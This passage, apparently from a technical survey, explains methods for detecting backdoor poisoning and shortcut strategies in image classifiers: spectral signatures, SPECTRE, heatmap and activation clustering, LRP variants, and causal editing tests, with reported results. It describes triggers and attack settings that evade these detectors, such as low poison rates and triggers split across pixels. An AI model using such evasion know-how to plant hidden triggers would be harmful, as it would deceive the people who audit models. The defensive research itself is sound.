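The defender doesn't know which examples are clean. If they whitened with the covariance of the whole class, the variance along the poison's direction would shrink to 1 as well, and the signature would disappear. Hayase and colleagues therefore use a robust estimator, which estimates the average and covariance of the clean majority despite the poison. It computes both from all the data, drops any points that are too extreme for a bell curve with those values, and repeats this on the remaining points until none are too extreme. Its guarantee assumes that the clean activations follow a bell curve.

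The number of examples the estimator needs also grows with d²/ε², which for 4,096 activations and 5% poison would be in the billions. SPECTRE therefore first reduces the activations to k dimensions, keeping the directions in which the class varies most. If k is too small, the direction of the poison is lost, and if it is too large, the estimator becomes unreliable. No single k worked for every attack, because one required k to be at most 55 and another required at least 85.

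After whitening, SPECTRE scores each example in a way that doesn't depend on a single direction. If h̃ᵢ is the whitened activation vector and Σ̃ is the covariance matrix of all the whitened vectors, the score is

τᵢ = h̃ᵢᵀ Q h̃ᵢ / tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

Here ‖Σ̃‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and tr(Q), the sum of Q's diagonal entries, only scales the score. With α = 0, all directions count equally, so the score depends only on the vector's length. As α grows, the direction with the largest variance gets more of the weight, and in the limit it gets all of it. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which gives that direction e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of a direction with the normal variance of 1.

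Scoring by the widest direction alone and scoring by length can both fail. When 500 images had the one-pixel trigger, scoring by the widest direction alone missed 118 of them, while scoring with α = 4 missed none. The poisoned images varied so much among themselves that the widest direction was 36 degrees away from the line between the two averages. In a weaker attack with 62 images, scoring by length missed 22, while scoring with α = 4 missed 5.

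The average score also helps choose k. SPECTRE tries many values of k, removes the suspects each time, whitens the class again using the remaining examples, and keeps the k that gives the highest average score. Across the attacks, this method found 98.2% of the poisoned images on average and 87.1% in the worst case. A fixed k of 100 found 86.8% on average and 4% in the worst case.

The defender can use the same number to identify the target class by picking the class with the highest average. This gave the right class in every experiment where the attack succeeded more than a third of the time. The defender then has to delete images from only one class, 375 instead of 3,750 in the example above. But some class always has the highest average, so the defender would pick a target class even in a clean dataset.

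Hayase and colleagues also tried triggers that the original method can hardly detect. When they added a faint wave pattern to 500 images, the original method found 19 of them, and the attack still succeeded 97.6% of the time. SPECTRE found 493 and reduced the success rate to 0.4%. Their version of activation clustering found 151, even though they specified which cluster had more poison. It reduced the activations with PCA, so the ICA version might have done better.

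According to Chen and colleagues, poisoned examples stand out because they keep the features of their source class. Hayase and colleagues also tested label-consistent attacks, which bear on this explanation because they use correctly labelled pictures of the target class. The attacker makes the pictures harder to recognise, then adds the trigger, so that the network learns to rely on it. Hayase and colleagues tried three ways of altering the pictures, with 125 poisoned images each time. The original method found 1, 0 and 28 of them, while SPECTRE found all 125 in each case. Poisoned examples can therefore leave a signature without an obviously wrong label, but the trigger may not be the only cause, because the alterations also make these pictures unusual.

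SPECTRE also missed poisoned images in some attacks that divided them among three trigger pixels and used all three pixels together at test time. With 125 poisoned images, it found at most one for three of the nine other pairs of classes, and for one of those three pairs the attack still succeeded 67% of the time. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had already merged the clean and poisoned images in an earlier layer, in which case rescaling the later activations could not separate them.

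### Later uses

Researchers still use the original score, often as one part of a larger defence. *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) applies it to federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without sharing their data. Each device flags suspicious examples with spectral signatures and activation clustering, then trains a small generator to imitate those examples. The server later uses the combined generators to make the model unlearn the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average attack success rate from 98.39% to 4.04%. Others have adapted the score to models that process program code, as in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025).

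## Which internal quantity should be clustered?

SpRAy clusters pixel heatmaps, which show where in the image the evidence for a label was. Activation clustering and spectral signatures use hidden activations, which show what the network represented, whether or not it affected the label. Two other candidates are relevance at a hidden layer and gradients. Hidden-layer relevance measures how much each represented feature contributed to the score, and LRP already computes it while working back to the pixels. A gradient shows how further training on an example would change the model's weights.

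### The same activations with different relevance

Suppose the last hidden layer of a network has three neurons. One responds to round buttons, one to rectangular keys and one to a dark background. The score for "remote control" is 2 × round − 1 × rectangular, and the score for "laptop" is 2 × rectangular − 1 × round. The background neuron has a weight of zero in both scores.

Two photographs, one of a remote control and one of a laptop, both produce the activations 4, 3 and 5. The network must therefore give them the same scores, 5 for "remote control" and 2 for "laptop", and it gets the laptop wrong. LRP always explains the score of one chosen class. If we choose the correct label for each photograph, we get:

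| | Round buttons | Rectangular keys | Dark background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of both photographs | 4 | 3 | 5 | |
| Relevance for "remote control" | 8 | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| Relevance for "laptop" | −4 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

The distance between the two photographs is 0 if we compare activations and 15 if we compare relevance. The dark background has the largest activation and no relevance.

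*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes four channels in a VGG-16 network that respond to similar features but affect its predictions differently. A channel is a set of neurons that detect the same feature at different positions in the picture. All four channels responded to buttons or keys, and their activations on the same photograph were partly alike. But the two channels for round buttons counted towards "remote control" and against "laptop", while a channel for keyboard keys did the opposite. The fourth hardly mattered for either class, though it was highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard".

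This advantage shrinks if we cluster one class at a time, as SpRAy and activation clustering do, because LRP then explains every input for the same class. If two inputs have identical activations in a layer, everything the network computes after that layer is also identical, and so is their relevance in that layer. Within a class, relevance therefore contains no information that the activations lack, but it weights the features differently. In the last hidden layer, relevance is each activation multiplied by a fixed weight. K-means could split the laptop photographs into dark and light backgrounds using these activations, but not using the relevance.

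### Heatmaps against activations on poisoned traffic signs

*Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering* (Schulth, Berghoff and Neu, 2022) applies k-means to LRP heatmaps and to activations from the same poisoned data. The experiments used more than 52,000 pictures of German traffic signs in 43 classes and a small network with about a million weights.

They tried three kinds of attack. In the standard one, they put a yellow-green sticker of 3 by 3 pixels on 50 km/h speed limit signs and labelled them as 80 km/h. In the second, a label-consistent attack, they put the sticker on distorted pictures of the target class and kept the correct labels. The third was also label-consistent but used a fainter trigger, which changed the colour values of a few pixels by a fixed amount.

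PCA reduced each activation vector to 10 numbers. The heatmaps were reduced to the pixels that made up the top 99% of the relevance, then compared using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance. This distance is based on how far apart the relevant pixels are within each heatmap, so two heatmaps that highlight stickers in different places can still count as similar.

In this table, "found" is the share of poisoned pictures that the method flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of clean pictures that it flagged. The poisoned share is the share of pictures in the attacked class that are poisoned.

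| Attack | Poisoned share | Activations: found | Activations: false alarms | Heatmaps: found | Heatmaps: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33% | 90.8% | 3.3% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Standard | 15% | 99.3% | 27.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Standard | 10% | 96.2% | 13.8% | 92.9% | 0% |
| Standard | 5% | 20.7% | 40.1% | 90.8% | 0.1% |
| Standard | 2% | 0% | 46.0% | 0% | 46.1% |
| Label-consistent | 33% | 97.2% | 0% | 98.7% | 0% |
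| Label-consistent | 5% | 84.2% | 0.1% | 96.3% | 0% |
| Label-consistent | 2% | 100% | 44.6% | 100% | 45.6% |
| Fainter trigger (64 of 255) | 33% | 90.4% | 7.1% | 74.1% | 1.0% |
| Faintest trigger (32 of 255) | 33% | 74.3% | 18.7% | 58.5% | 7.1% |

Clustering the heatmaps had its biggest advantage in the standard attack with 5% poison, where clustering the activations failed. With 10% poison, clustering the activations found slightly more of the poisoned pictures than clustering the heatmaps did, but it also flagged many clean ones.

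Both methods failed at 2%, although the standard backdoor still worked on every triggered test picture. The 0% and 100% in those rows come from the same failure. K-means split the clean pictures roughly in half and put all the poisoned ones in the same cluster.

For the fainter triggers, clustering activations found more of the poisoned data than clustering heatmaps did, but again caused more false alarms. This is an exception to the claim in Schulth and colleagues' abstract that heatmap clustering "consistently performs better". The exception matters less for the faintest trigger, because the backdoor worked only about a quarter of the time.

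The experiment also doesn't show that heatmaps are generally better to cluster than activations, because the distance measure changed too. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance may explain much of the gain in the standard attack, where the sticker's position varied. The activations may also have been at a disadvantage, since Chen and colleagues got better results with ICA than with PCA.

Most of the figures come from single runs, which can mislead. For the label-consistent attack with 33% poison, clustering the activations gave 99.1% accuracy in the single run but averaged 90.4% when Schulth and colleagues repeated the attack ten times with different trigger positions and images. Clustering the heatmaps averaged 99.8%, so the heatmaps' advantage in this attack is probably real. In all the experiments, the researchers assumed the defender already knew which class to examine.

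### Clustering relevance in a hidden layer

Ordinary SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, so it has trouble with artefacts that appear in different places in different images. Using relevance from a hidden layer is a simpler solution than a special distance measure. We can take the maximum or sum of the relevance in each channel, which gives one number per channel wherever the feature was in the image.

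In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) compared the two versions of SpRAy on a network that detects melanoma in photographs of skin. They had added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to some of the melanoma pictures. The dataset also contained real artefacts, including rulers beside the lesion. The pictures with the black circle, which is always in the same place, formed a cluster in both versions. The pictures with rulers formed a cluster only with hidden relevance. In the pixel version, they were scattered across the whole plot.

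This is good evidence that hidden relevance can reveal a group that pixel heatmaps miss, although it comes from reading two-dimensional plots of one network. Pixel heatmaps may be good enough when the images are roughly aligned, as brain scans usually are. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* uses them, after reducing the scans and heatmaps to a resolution of 2 millimetres.

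The best layer also depends on the class. When Anders and colleagues computed their separability score for different layers of VGG-16, "laptop" and "mountain bike" scored highest at the input pixels. Their artefacts, the laptop lid and the grey border, stay in nearly the same place from image to image. "Swimming trunks" scored highest at an intermediate layer, where one of the clusters contained the bare torsos. An analyst who looks at only one layer could miss one kind of feature or the other.

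Anders and colleagues also tested how well activations reveal an accidental artefact. They added a small grey patch to some CIFAR-10 pictures and used spectral signatures to look for the altered pictures. In the backdoor version, they patched 10% of all the training pictures and labelled them "aeroplane". In the Clever Hans version, they patched 25% of the real aeroplanes. Spectral signatures ranked the backdoored pictures perfectly, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 1.0, but did hardly better than chance on the Clever Hans pictures, with an AUC of about 0.5.

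Anders and colleagues suggest that the classifier labels a backdoored picture using the patch alone, while a real aeroplane with a patch also has the usual features of an aeroplane. This is plausible, but the two versions also differed in other ways. The backdoored pictures made up about half of their class and showed other objects, which would set them apart even without the patch. They took the result as a reason to use relevance instead, but this experiment didn't test relevance on the same pictures.

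### Tracing relevance through chosen channels

A cluster of hidden relevance vectors is harder to interpret than a cluster of heatmaps. An analyst may learn that channel 361 was important for a group of pictures without knowing what the channel detects. Concept relevance propagation (Achtibat et al.) helps by making a separate heatmap for each channel.

It runs LRP backwards from the output as usual, but at a chosen layer it keeps the relevance of the selected channels and sets all the rest to zero. It then continues down to the pixels. If θ is the set of selected channels, the amount that neuron j passes down to neuron i is

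Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ if j is in θ, and 0 otherwise

In the tiny horse network, the heatmap of the photograph with a tag was 4 for the horse pixel, 10 for the tag and −1 for the sky. Keeping only neuron A gives 4, 4 and 0, and keeping only neuron B gives 0, 6 and −1. The two add up to the full heatmap, but we need the separate maps to see that B responds to the tag and not to the horse.

To find out what a channel detects, Achtibat and colleagues also collect the pictures in which it had the most relevance, and crop them to the parts that mattered. The usual practice is to collect the pictures with the highest activation. Judging by those pictures, one group of channels seemed to detect only white strokes, but the pictures with the highest relevance showed that the network used the strokes to detect writing.

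The heatmap for a photograph from the ImageNet class "safe" was bright along a watermark. Switching off the 20 channels with the most relevance in that area, one after another, changed the network's confidence, but the network could still recognise the safe. One of the channels, number 361, was also relevant for similar watermarks in "whistle", "mop", "screw" and several other classes. But the network used the same channel to detect a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, so deleting it would remove legitimate features too. Clustering one class at a time would not have revealed this overlap.

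### Typical and unusual strategies

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, use hidden relevance to describe each class by a few typical strategies, which they call prototypes. They compute a relevance vector ν for every training picture of the class, with one number per channel, and fit a mixture of Gaussians to these vectors:

p(ν) = Σᵢ λᵢ N(ν; μᵢ, Σᵢ)

Each Gaussian is a bell-shaped cloud of points with its own centre μᵢ and a covariance matrix Σᵢ that describes the cloud's spread and direction. The weights λᵢ add up to 1. Each centre is a prototype, shown as the nearest training image. Unlike k-means, the mixture can describe long or tilted clouds.

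After training, the mixture can also be used to detect when the network has reached its label for a new picture in an unusual way, because log p(ν) is then low. The difference ν − μᵢ shows which features the network relied on more or less than usual. For one flamingo, it relied more on water and less on the colour red than it did for the nearest prototype.

For the ImageNet class "carton", the most relevant feature of the prototype was the Chinese watermark. This artefact was part of the typical strategy, so a search for outliers alone might have missed it. Another, unusual group of pictures showed cats sitting in cartons, and cat features counted as evidence for "carton". With eight prototypes, this group had its own prototype. Other prototypes revealed wrong labels, such as tigers in the class "tiger cat" and buses in a class meant for railway carriages.

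Dreyer and colleagues also compared relevance with activations. They took eight related ImageNet classes at a time, such as eight kinds of cat, fitted a Gaussian to each class, and measured how often a new picture was closest to the Gaussian of its own class. Averaged over the layers, accuracy was 56% to 71% with relevance, depending on the network, and 25% to 42% with activations, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Relevance was also better for detecting pictures from other classes of the same family, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.83, compared with 0.54 to 0.61 for activations.

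This test probably favours relevance, because it measures how well pictures with different labels are separated. If LRP explains each picture for its own class, the relevance vectors will differ between classes for the same reason as in the remote control example. The test doesn't measure how well either quantity separates two strategies behind the same label. Activations also gave more stable prototypes, which changed less when the researchers computed them from different parts of the data.

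The clustering method mattered less than the quantity being clustered. Replacing the mixture with k-means lowered the share of correct answers by 1 to 4 percentage points.

On a dataset of bird species, the mixture detected pictures from unrelated datasets with an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.92 for the network's confidence. But on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, an existing detector based on the output scores did slightly better on average than the mixture.

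In one failure, the mixture accepted a blurry picture from another dataset as a typical "Windsor tie", because the network had learned from many low-resolution pictures to treat blur as evidence for that class.

The mixture needs a lot of data. For a layer with 512 channels, each covariance matrix has 131,328 separate entries, while an ImageNet class has about 1,300 training pictures to divide among its Gaussians. Dreyer and colleagues warn that the estimates become unstable with few pictures. The analyst also has to choose the number of prototypes, and using more of them makes the results depend more on which pictures are in the data.

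### Clustering gradients

Gradients depend on the model's errors as well as its features. Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, explain this using logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability p between 0 and 1. If x is the feature vector and y is the correct label, 0 or 1, the gradient is

(p − y) · (x, 1)

The gradient is the feature vector multiplied by the error (the predicted probability minus the label), with the error added as a last entry. Suppose two examples both have the label 1. The first has the features (2, 1) and the model gives it a probability of 0.98, so its gradient is (−0.04, −0.02, −0.02). The second has the features (1, 3) and the model gives it a probability of only 0.10, so its gradient is (−0.9, −2.7, −0.9). Examples that the model gets confidently right have gradients close to zero,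 however different their features are, while the gradients of examples it gets badly wrong stay spread out.

Clustering gradients instead of features helps when a model fails on a small group. Zeng and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of artificial pictures that combine two types of bird with two types of background. They extracted features with a trained network and trained a logistic regression on them. They then ran k-means and compared the clusters with the true groups using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. K-means scored 0.39 on the features and 0.72 on the gradients.

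The same property could be a weakness when searching for Clever Hans strategies. A classifier that relies on the copyright tag classifies the tagged horses correctly, so their gradients may shrink towards zero along with those of the other horses. The gradients of poisoned examples could also shrink once the network has learned the attacker's label for them. Gradients therefore seem best suited to finding groups on which a shortcut fails.

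*ExMap* (2024) clusters heatmaps to guess which group each picture belongs to, then passes these guesses to existing methods for training a model that works for every group. In its experiments too, heatmaps were more useful than raw features.

### What each choice costs

| Quantity | Computation for each input | What a person can look at |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | One forward pass | The inputs in each cluster |
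| Pixel heatmap | One forward and one backward pass | Bright areas on each picture |
| Hidden relevance | The same two passes, which cover every layer | The most relevant channels, with example pictures |
| Gradient | One forward and one backward pass | The inputs in each cluster and the model's errors on them |

Activations are the easiest to obtain and take the least computation. LRP needs a suitable rule for every type of layer, and Schulth and colleagues had to add rules for their network. SHAP and LIME, two other popular explanation methods, are much slower. Dreyer and colleagues rejected them because they need many forward passes for each picture.

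Comparing inputs can take more computation than the passes through the network. Schulth and colleagues report a "drastically longer run time" for heatmap clustering, because the computation for each Gromov–Wasserstein distance grows with the square of the number of relevant pixels. A full gradient has one entry per model weight, or about 138 million for VGG-16. Zeng and colleagues avoided such large gradients by taking them only for the logistic regression.

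People can misread pixel heatmaps, even though these look the easiest to read. Achtibat and colleagues asked people recruited online whether a black border around a picture had influenced a network's prediction, with 25 participants for each type of explanation. Those who saw heatmaps for separate channels, with example pictures, recognised the border's influence 89% of the time and correctly ruled it out 73% of the time. With the next best method, a single heatmap called Grad-CAM, the figures were 75% and 53%, and guessing would give 50%. But participants rated the separate heatmaps as the least clear explanation. They also knew which artefact to look for, while an analyst who opens a new cluster doesn't.

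A channel that responds to several unrelated things can be hard to interpret, even with example pictures. Sparse autoencoders might help, because they re-express the activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Pahde and colleagues mention them as an option, but their experiments use channels and directions in the activations.

Researchers can also combine the quantities. Schulth and colleagues suggest running activation clustering first and saving the slower heatmap clustering for classes that look suspicious. Pahde and colleagues instead start with a few pictures from a suspicious cluster, which can come from clustering relevance, and use a linear classifier to find the artefact's direction in the activations, as Anders and colleagues did. They then rank the whole dataset along this direction to find pictures that the cluster missed. A person checks the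 highest-ranked pictures and corrects the labels, and the researchers fit the direction again. These directions generally found artefacts better than the best single channel, but only in a suitable layer. For pacemakers in chest X-rays, the later layers worked but the early ones did not.

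## Does a separate cluster prove a separate mechanism?

Suppose an analyst finds a tight cluster of "horse" heatmaps that are all bright in one corner, and concludes that the classifier has a separate strategy for those photographs. The conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The heatmap or activation vector reflects what the network used to choose the label.
2. Two vectors lie far apart if the network computed the label in different ways, and close together if it didn't.
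3. The clusters exist in the data, and the algorithm didn't create them.
4. The feature that the members of a cluster share is the cause of their label.

Each premise can fail while the other three hold.

### Do heatmaps show what the network used?

Hidden activations are accurate by definition because they are the numbers the network computed. But some of them, like that of the dark background neuron in the remote control example, have no effect on the label. A heatmap should leave such features out, but researchers have argued since 2018 about whether it does.

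If a heatmap shows what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heatmap methods this way, randomizing the weights one layer at a time, starting at the output, and comparing each new heatmap with the original. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its heatmaps hardly changed and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no training.

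The result was mixed for a method that multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. The outline of a bird stayed visible after many layers had been randomised, but the signs of the scores, which separate evidence for the label from evidence against it, were scrambled almost at once. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues found in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) that the multiplication copies the input's structure into the heatmap whatever the weights are.

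In networks like the tiny horse network, which has no biases and sets negative totals to zero, the basic LRP rule gives the same scores as multiplying each pixel value by its gradient. For the photograph with a tag, neuron C is off, so the score is 2A + B, or 4 × horse + 5 × tag − 1 × sky. The gradients are therefore 4, 5 and −1. Multiplying them by the pixel values 1, 2 and 1 gives 4, 10 and −1, which is the LRP heatmap.

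Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a more serious problem with other LRP rules. They computed two heatmaps for the same picture, one explaining "Persian cat" and the other "King Charles spaniel". With a rule that passes back only positive contributions, the heatmaps were almost identical.

To see how this can happen, suppose every layer has two neurons, and each passes 75% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 25% to the other. If all the relevance starts on the left, the split is 75 to 25 after one layer, about 52 to 48 after five, and almost exactly 50 to 50 after ten. Starting on the right leads to the same result, so the heatmap no longer depends on the class it is supposed to explain. Negative shares can prevent this. If each neuron passes on 150% and −50% instead, the difference between left and right doubles at every layer.

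Sixt and colleagues proved that long chains of non-negative steps converge in this way under fairly general conditions. In their experiments, the popular rule that weights positive contributions by 2 and negative ones by −1 also converged, but the basic rule did not. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the 2 and −1 rule for their neural network but not for the Fisher vector classifier. The criticism therefore hardly affects the copyright tag clusters, but it weakens the heatmap evidence about the neural network. For the network, the edits to the tag and the padding are better evidence than the heatmaps.

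Clustering one class at a time would not expose this problem, because every heatmap explains the same class. The clusters might reflect what the early layers respond to, whether or not the later layers use it.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), a group that includes several of LRP's developers, replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test, in which they blurred the 30 regions that a heatmap ranked highest and measured how far the classifier's score fell. Several LRP rules did poorly on the randomisation test but clearly better than the gradient methods on the occlusion test.

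Binder and colleagues give two reasons for the disagreement. First, a heatmap made of random dots would get an excellent score on the randomisation test, because it never resembles the previous one. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the grass stays irrelevant whatever happens above them. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one neuron's activation is ten times another's, and both feed the same neuron through random weights. When the stronger one contributes a positive amount, the weaker one contributes more only about 3% of the time. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether a heatmap depends on the weights at all, but can't rank the methods that pass.

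The argument against ranking is convincing, but it doesn't explain the results for the cat and the spaniel, because that comparison involved no randomisation. Both sets of results can be right. Most ImageNet pictures show one main object, so a heatmap that marks striking objects regardless of class would do well when researchers blur its brightest regions. A horse photograph with a copyright tag is a harder case, because it contains two possible reasons for the label and the heatmap has to show which one the classifier used.

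Later work hasn't ended the dispute. In deletion tests, *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) found that LRP was among the methods whose top-ranked pixels mattered most to the classifier. But *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that the heatmaps of one LRP variant stayed almost unchanged when the last three layers of VGG-16 were random. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes as a compromise that such heatmaps represent the information a network used, but not a score for each pixel. Researchers still run the randomisation test, but now warn about its limits. For example, *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that heatmaps can stay deceptively similar because the structure of the input survives.

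Heatmaps can also mark a feature that the network ignores. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained some models to rely on a planted tag and others not to. They compared each model's heatmaps of tagged pictures with an ideal map that is bright only on the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For dog breeds, heatmaps from integrated gradients, a common method, scored 0.79 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.77 for the model that didn't. For X-rays of hands, the scores were further apart, 0.67 and 0.46. They didn't test LRP, but heatmaps that are bright on a tag could evidently form a cluster even if the tag has little effect on the predictions.

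The same study found that heatmaps rarely revealed a tag that users hadn't been warned about. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this for some methods. The finding may be less of a problem for SpRAy, because the study measured this only on pictures without the tag, while SpRAy covers the whole dataset, including any tagged pictures.

### One strategy in two clusters

Clustering can put even accurate heatmaps in the wrong groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues count the portrait and landscape tag clusters as two of the Fisher vector classifier's four strategies for horses. But the classifier relied on the same copyright tag in both, so it makes more sense to call them one strategy that the clustering split by the tag's position.

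The split occurs because the heatmaps are compared cell by cell. Suppose a heatmap has 10 units of relevance, all in one cell on the tag. Its distance from a second heatmap is √200, or about 14, whether the second has its 10 units in the neighbouring cell or in one cell on the rider. Moving the tag by one cell therefore changes the distance as much as shifting the relevance from the tag to the rider.

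SpRAy gave a similar result when Lapuschkin and colleagues applied it to a network playing the Atari game *Video Pinball*. Each heatmap explained the network's choice of action at one moment. For about half of the 95-second recording, the network nudged the table to move the ball up and down through the same scoring target. SpRAy divided the heatmaps of this behavior into two clusters, one with the ball high on the screen and one with it low.

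Pooling the relevance in each channel of a hidden layer would remove most differences in position, but not the more basic problem that vectors can differ simply because the inputs do. In the tiny horse network, the score for the photograph with a tag is 4 × horse + 5 × tag − 1 × sky. For the photograph without one, neuron B is off and C is on, so the score is 13 × horse − 4 × tag. The two heatmaps correctly differ because the formulas do.

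A third photograph has the pixel values 0, 3 and 2. It turns on the same neurons as the tagged photograph, so it has the same formula, and its score is again 13. But its heatmap is 0, 15 and −2 instead of 4, 10 and −1, even though the network did the same calculation on both photographs.

In a large network, almost every picture switches on a different set of neurons and so has its own formula. Comparing formulas therefore isn't enough to separate strategies, because somebody still has to decide which differences are large enough to count.

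### Two strategies in one cluster

The opposite error occurs when two features occupy the same pixels. A network could recognise a red 3 by its shape or by its colour, and the heatmap is bright along the strokes of the digit either way.

Whether clustering can tell reliance on shape from reliance on redness depends on whether the heatmap keeps a separate score for each colour channel. A colour picture has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, and LRP gives each of them a score. Suppose a pixel gets the scores 4, 4 and 4 when the network relies on shape, and 12, 0 and 0 when it relies on redness. These sets of scores are easy to separate, but software usually adds up the three scores to draw a heatmap, which gives 12 in both cases.

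Overlap doesn't always hide a strategy, since the separability score of Anders and colleagues detected most of the coloured digits that misled their networks.

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that heatmaps can also miss a reliance on size and can't highlight something that is absent. One of their datasets has 1,507 microscope images of follicles, the small structures in an ovary that contain egg cells. Biologists tell "growing" follicles from "primordial" ones by the layers of cells around the egg. Growing follicles also tend to be larger, and sorting the images by size alone would get 82% of them right. A heatmap that is bright on the follicle fits both strategies, so images classified by size and images classified by cell layers could easily end up in one cluster.

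Blur is another feature without a clear location. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on a blurred background, and none of the heatmap methods they tried reliably revealed this.

### Are the clusters in the data?

K-means splits any set of points, and the eigengap depends on how many neighbours the analyst links, so an algorithm can produce clusters that aren't in the data. Repeating the analysis with other settings helps but isn't sufficient, because an algorithm can split an even spread of points down the middle every time. Checking whether few points lie between the clusters is more informative.

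The horse heatmaps show that the separation between clusters can reveal little about strategies. The two tag clusters shared a strategy, although they lay well apart from everything else. The cluster for show-jumping hurdles was only part of the main cloud, but its heatmaps highlighted something quite different from the horse.

A real gap between clusters can also come from the data rather than the network. The tag clusters are separate because the photographs are usually either clearly upright or clearly wide. SpRAy split the raw Atari video frames into many small groups, mostly short stretches of time, because successive frames look alike.

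### The hurdles

Even if a cluster passes all these checks, the feature its members share may not cause the label. Lapuschkin and colleagues encountered this problem when they examined the hurdles more closely.

They measured each classifier's recall on horse photographs grouped by properties such as brightness, the size of the horse, the shape of the rectangle around it, and whether the picture contained a tag or a hurdle. Both classifiers recognised a larger share of the horses in photographs with hurdles than in those without. On these figures alone, both seemed to use the hurdles as evidence.

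But many of the photographs with hurdles also showed a horse from the front in mid-jump, which makes the rectangle around it tall and narrow. The neural network recognised every horse in the photographs with the tallest and narrowest rectangles. Its heatmaps for these photographs were bright on the horse and the rider's knees but not on the hurdle, where the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps were bright.

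An invented example shows how large such an effect can be. Suppose a network ignores hurdles and recognises 95% of horses seen from the front and 70% of other horses. The horse is seen from the front in 36 of the 40 photographs with hurdles and in 12 of the 60 without.

| | From the front | Other views | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| With hurdles | 36 photographs, 95% | 4 photographs, 70% | 92.5% |
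| Without hurdles | 12 photographs, 95% | 48 photographs, 70% | 75% |

Overall recall differs by 17.5 percentage points even though hurdles have no effect. An analyst could discover that hurdles have no effect by comparing only photographs with the same view, but would first have to think of view as a possible factor.

Clusters can mislead in the same way, because they too show only which features occur together. According to Chen and colleagues, the poisoned traffic signs cluster because they look like stop signs, but the sticker makes the network label them as speed limit signs. An analyst who described the cluster by its most obvious shared feature would name the wrong cause. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists this kind of causal misreading among the standard misuses of heatmaps.

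Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that the neural network didn't use the hurdles. This is plausible, but the evidence consists only of heatmaps, made with the rule that Sixt and colleagues later criticised. Nobody removed the hurdles from the photographs to see whether the network still recognised the horses.

### Editing a feature in or out

The most direct way to test whether a feature affects the label is to change only that feature. The tag removal test does this, so it is stronger evidence than the tag clusters. For a suspected backdoor, retraining without the cluster's examples serves a similar purpose.

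Removing a feature can leave the score unchanged even when adding that feature to another picture is enough to produce a high score, so we need to test both. In the tiny horse network, removing the tag from its photograph leaves the score at 13 because neuron C compensates. But adding the tag to a picture that has no horse (pixel values 0, 0 and 1) raises the score from 0 to 9.

In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues turned the second kind of edit into a measurement. They took pictures that the model did not assign to the tag's class, added the tag to each, and computed

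spurious score = pictures that switch to the tag's class / all pictures edited

A model was classed as relying on the tag if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and every planted feature. The score doesn't depend on any heatmap, but someone has to know which feature to add, and clustering can suggest one.

A crude edit can have side effects because it makes the picture unlike anything in the training data. This is partly why it was useful to try six kinds of padding in the aeroplane test.

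### Projecting out a hidden direction

Some features, such as the staining of a tissue sample, are hard to edit in an image. Researchers can instead remove the feature's direction from the hidden activations, as Anders and colleagues did in the second version of their correction. If the predictions change, the network was using something in that direction.

Bender and colleagues tested this on pictures of a square in front of a background. The correct label depended on the square's brightness, but in the training data the background's brightness nearly always matched it. They averaged accuracy over four groups, one for each combination of label and background brightness, so a network that relied entirely on the background would score about 50%. The original network scored 51.1%. Projecting out the background's direction raised this to 78.6%, which is strong evidence that the network had been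 using the background.

This test can't show which feature changed the predictions if the direction contains more than the analyst intended, as the mannequin direction in the class "stole" did.

### Generating counterfactual images

Both tests above require someone to already suspect that the classifier uses a particular feature, but counterfactual images do not. A program alters a picture as little as possible until the classifier changes its label, and a person then looks at what changed. Modern versions use a generative model to keep the result realistic, because changes too small for a person to see are often enough to fool a classifier.

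Bender and colleagues also use these images to correct the classifier. A "teacher", who can be a person or another model, judges whether each altered picture really deserves the new label. If the program changed a smile into a serious expression, it does. If the program only changed a copyright tag, the picture keeps its old label. The classifier then trains on the altered pictures, and the process can start again. The examples that they show changed in the way we would hope:

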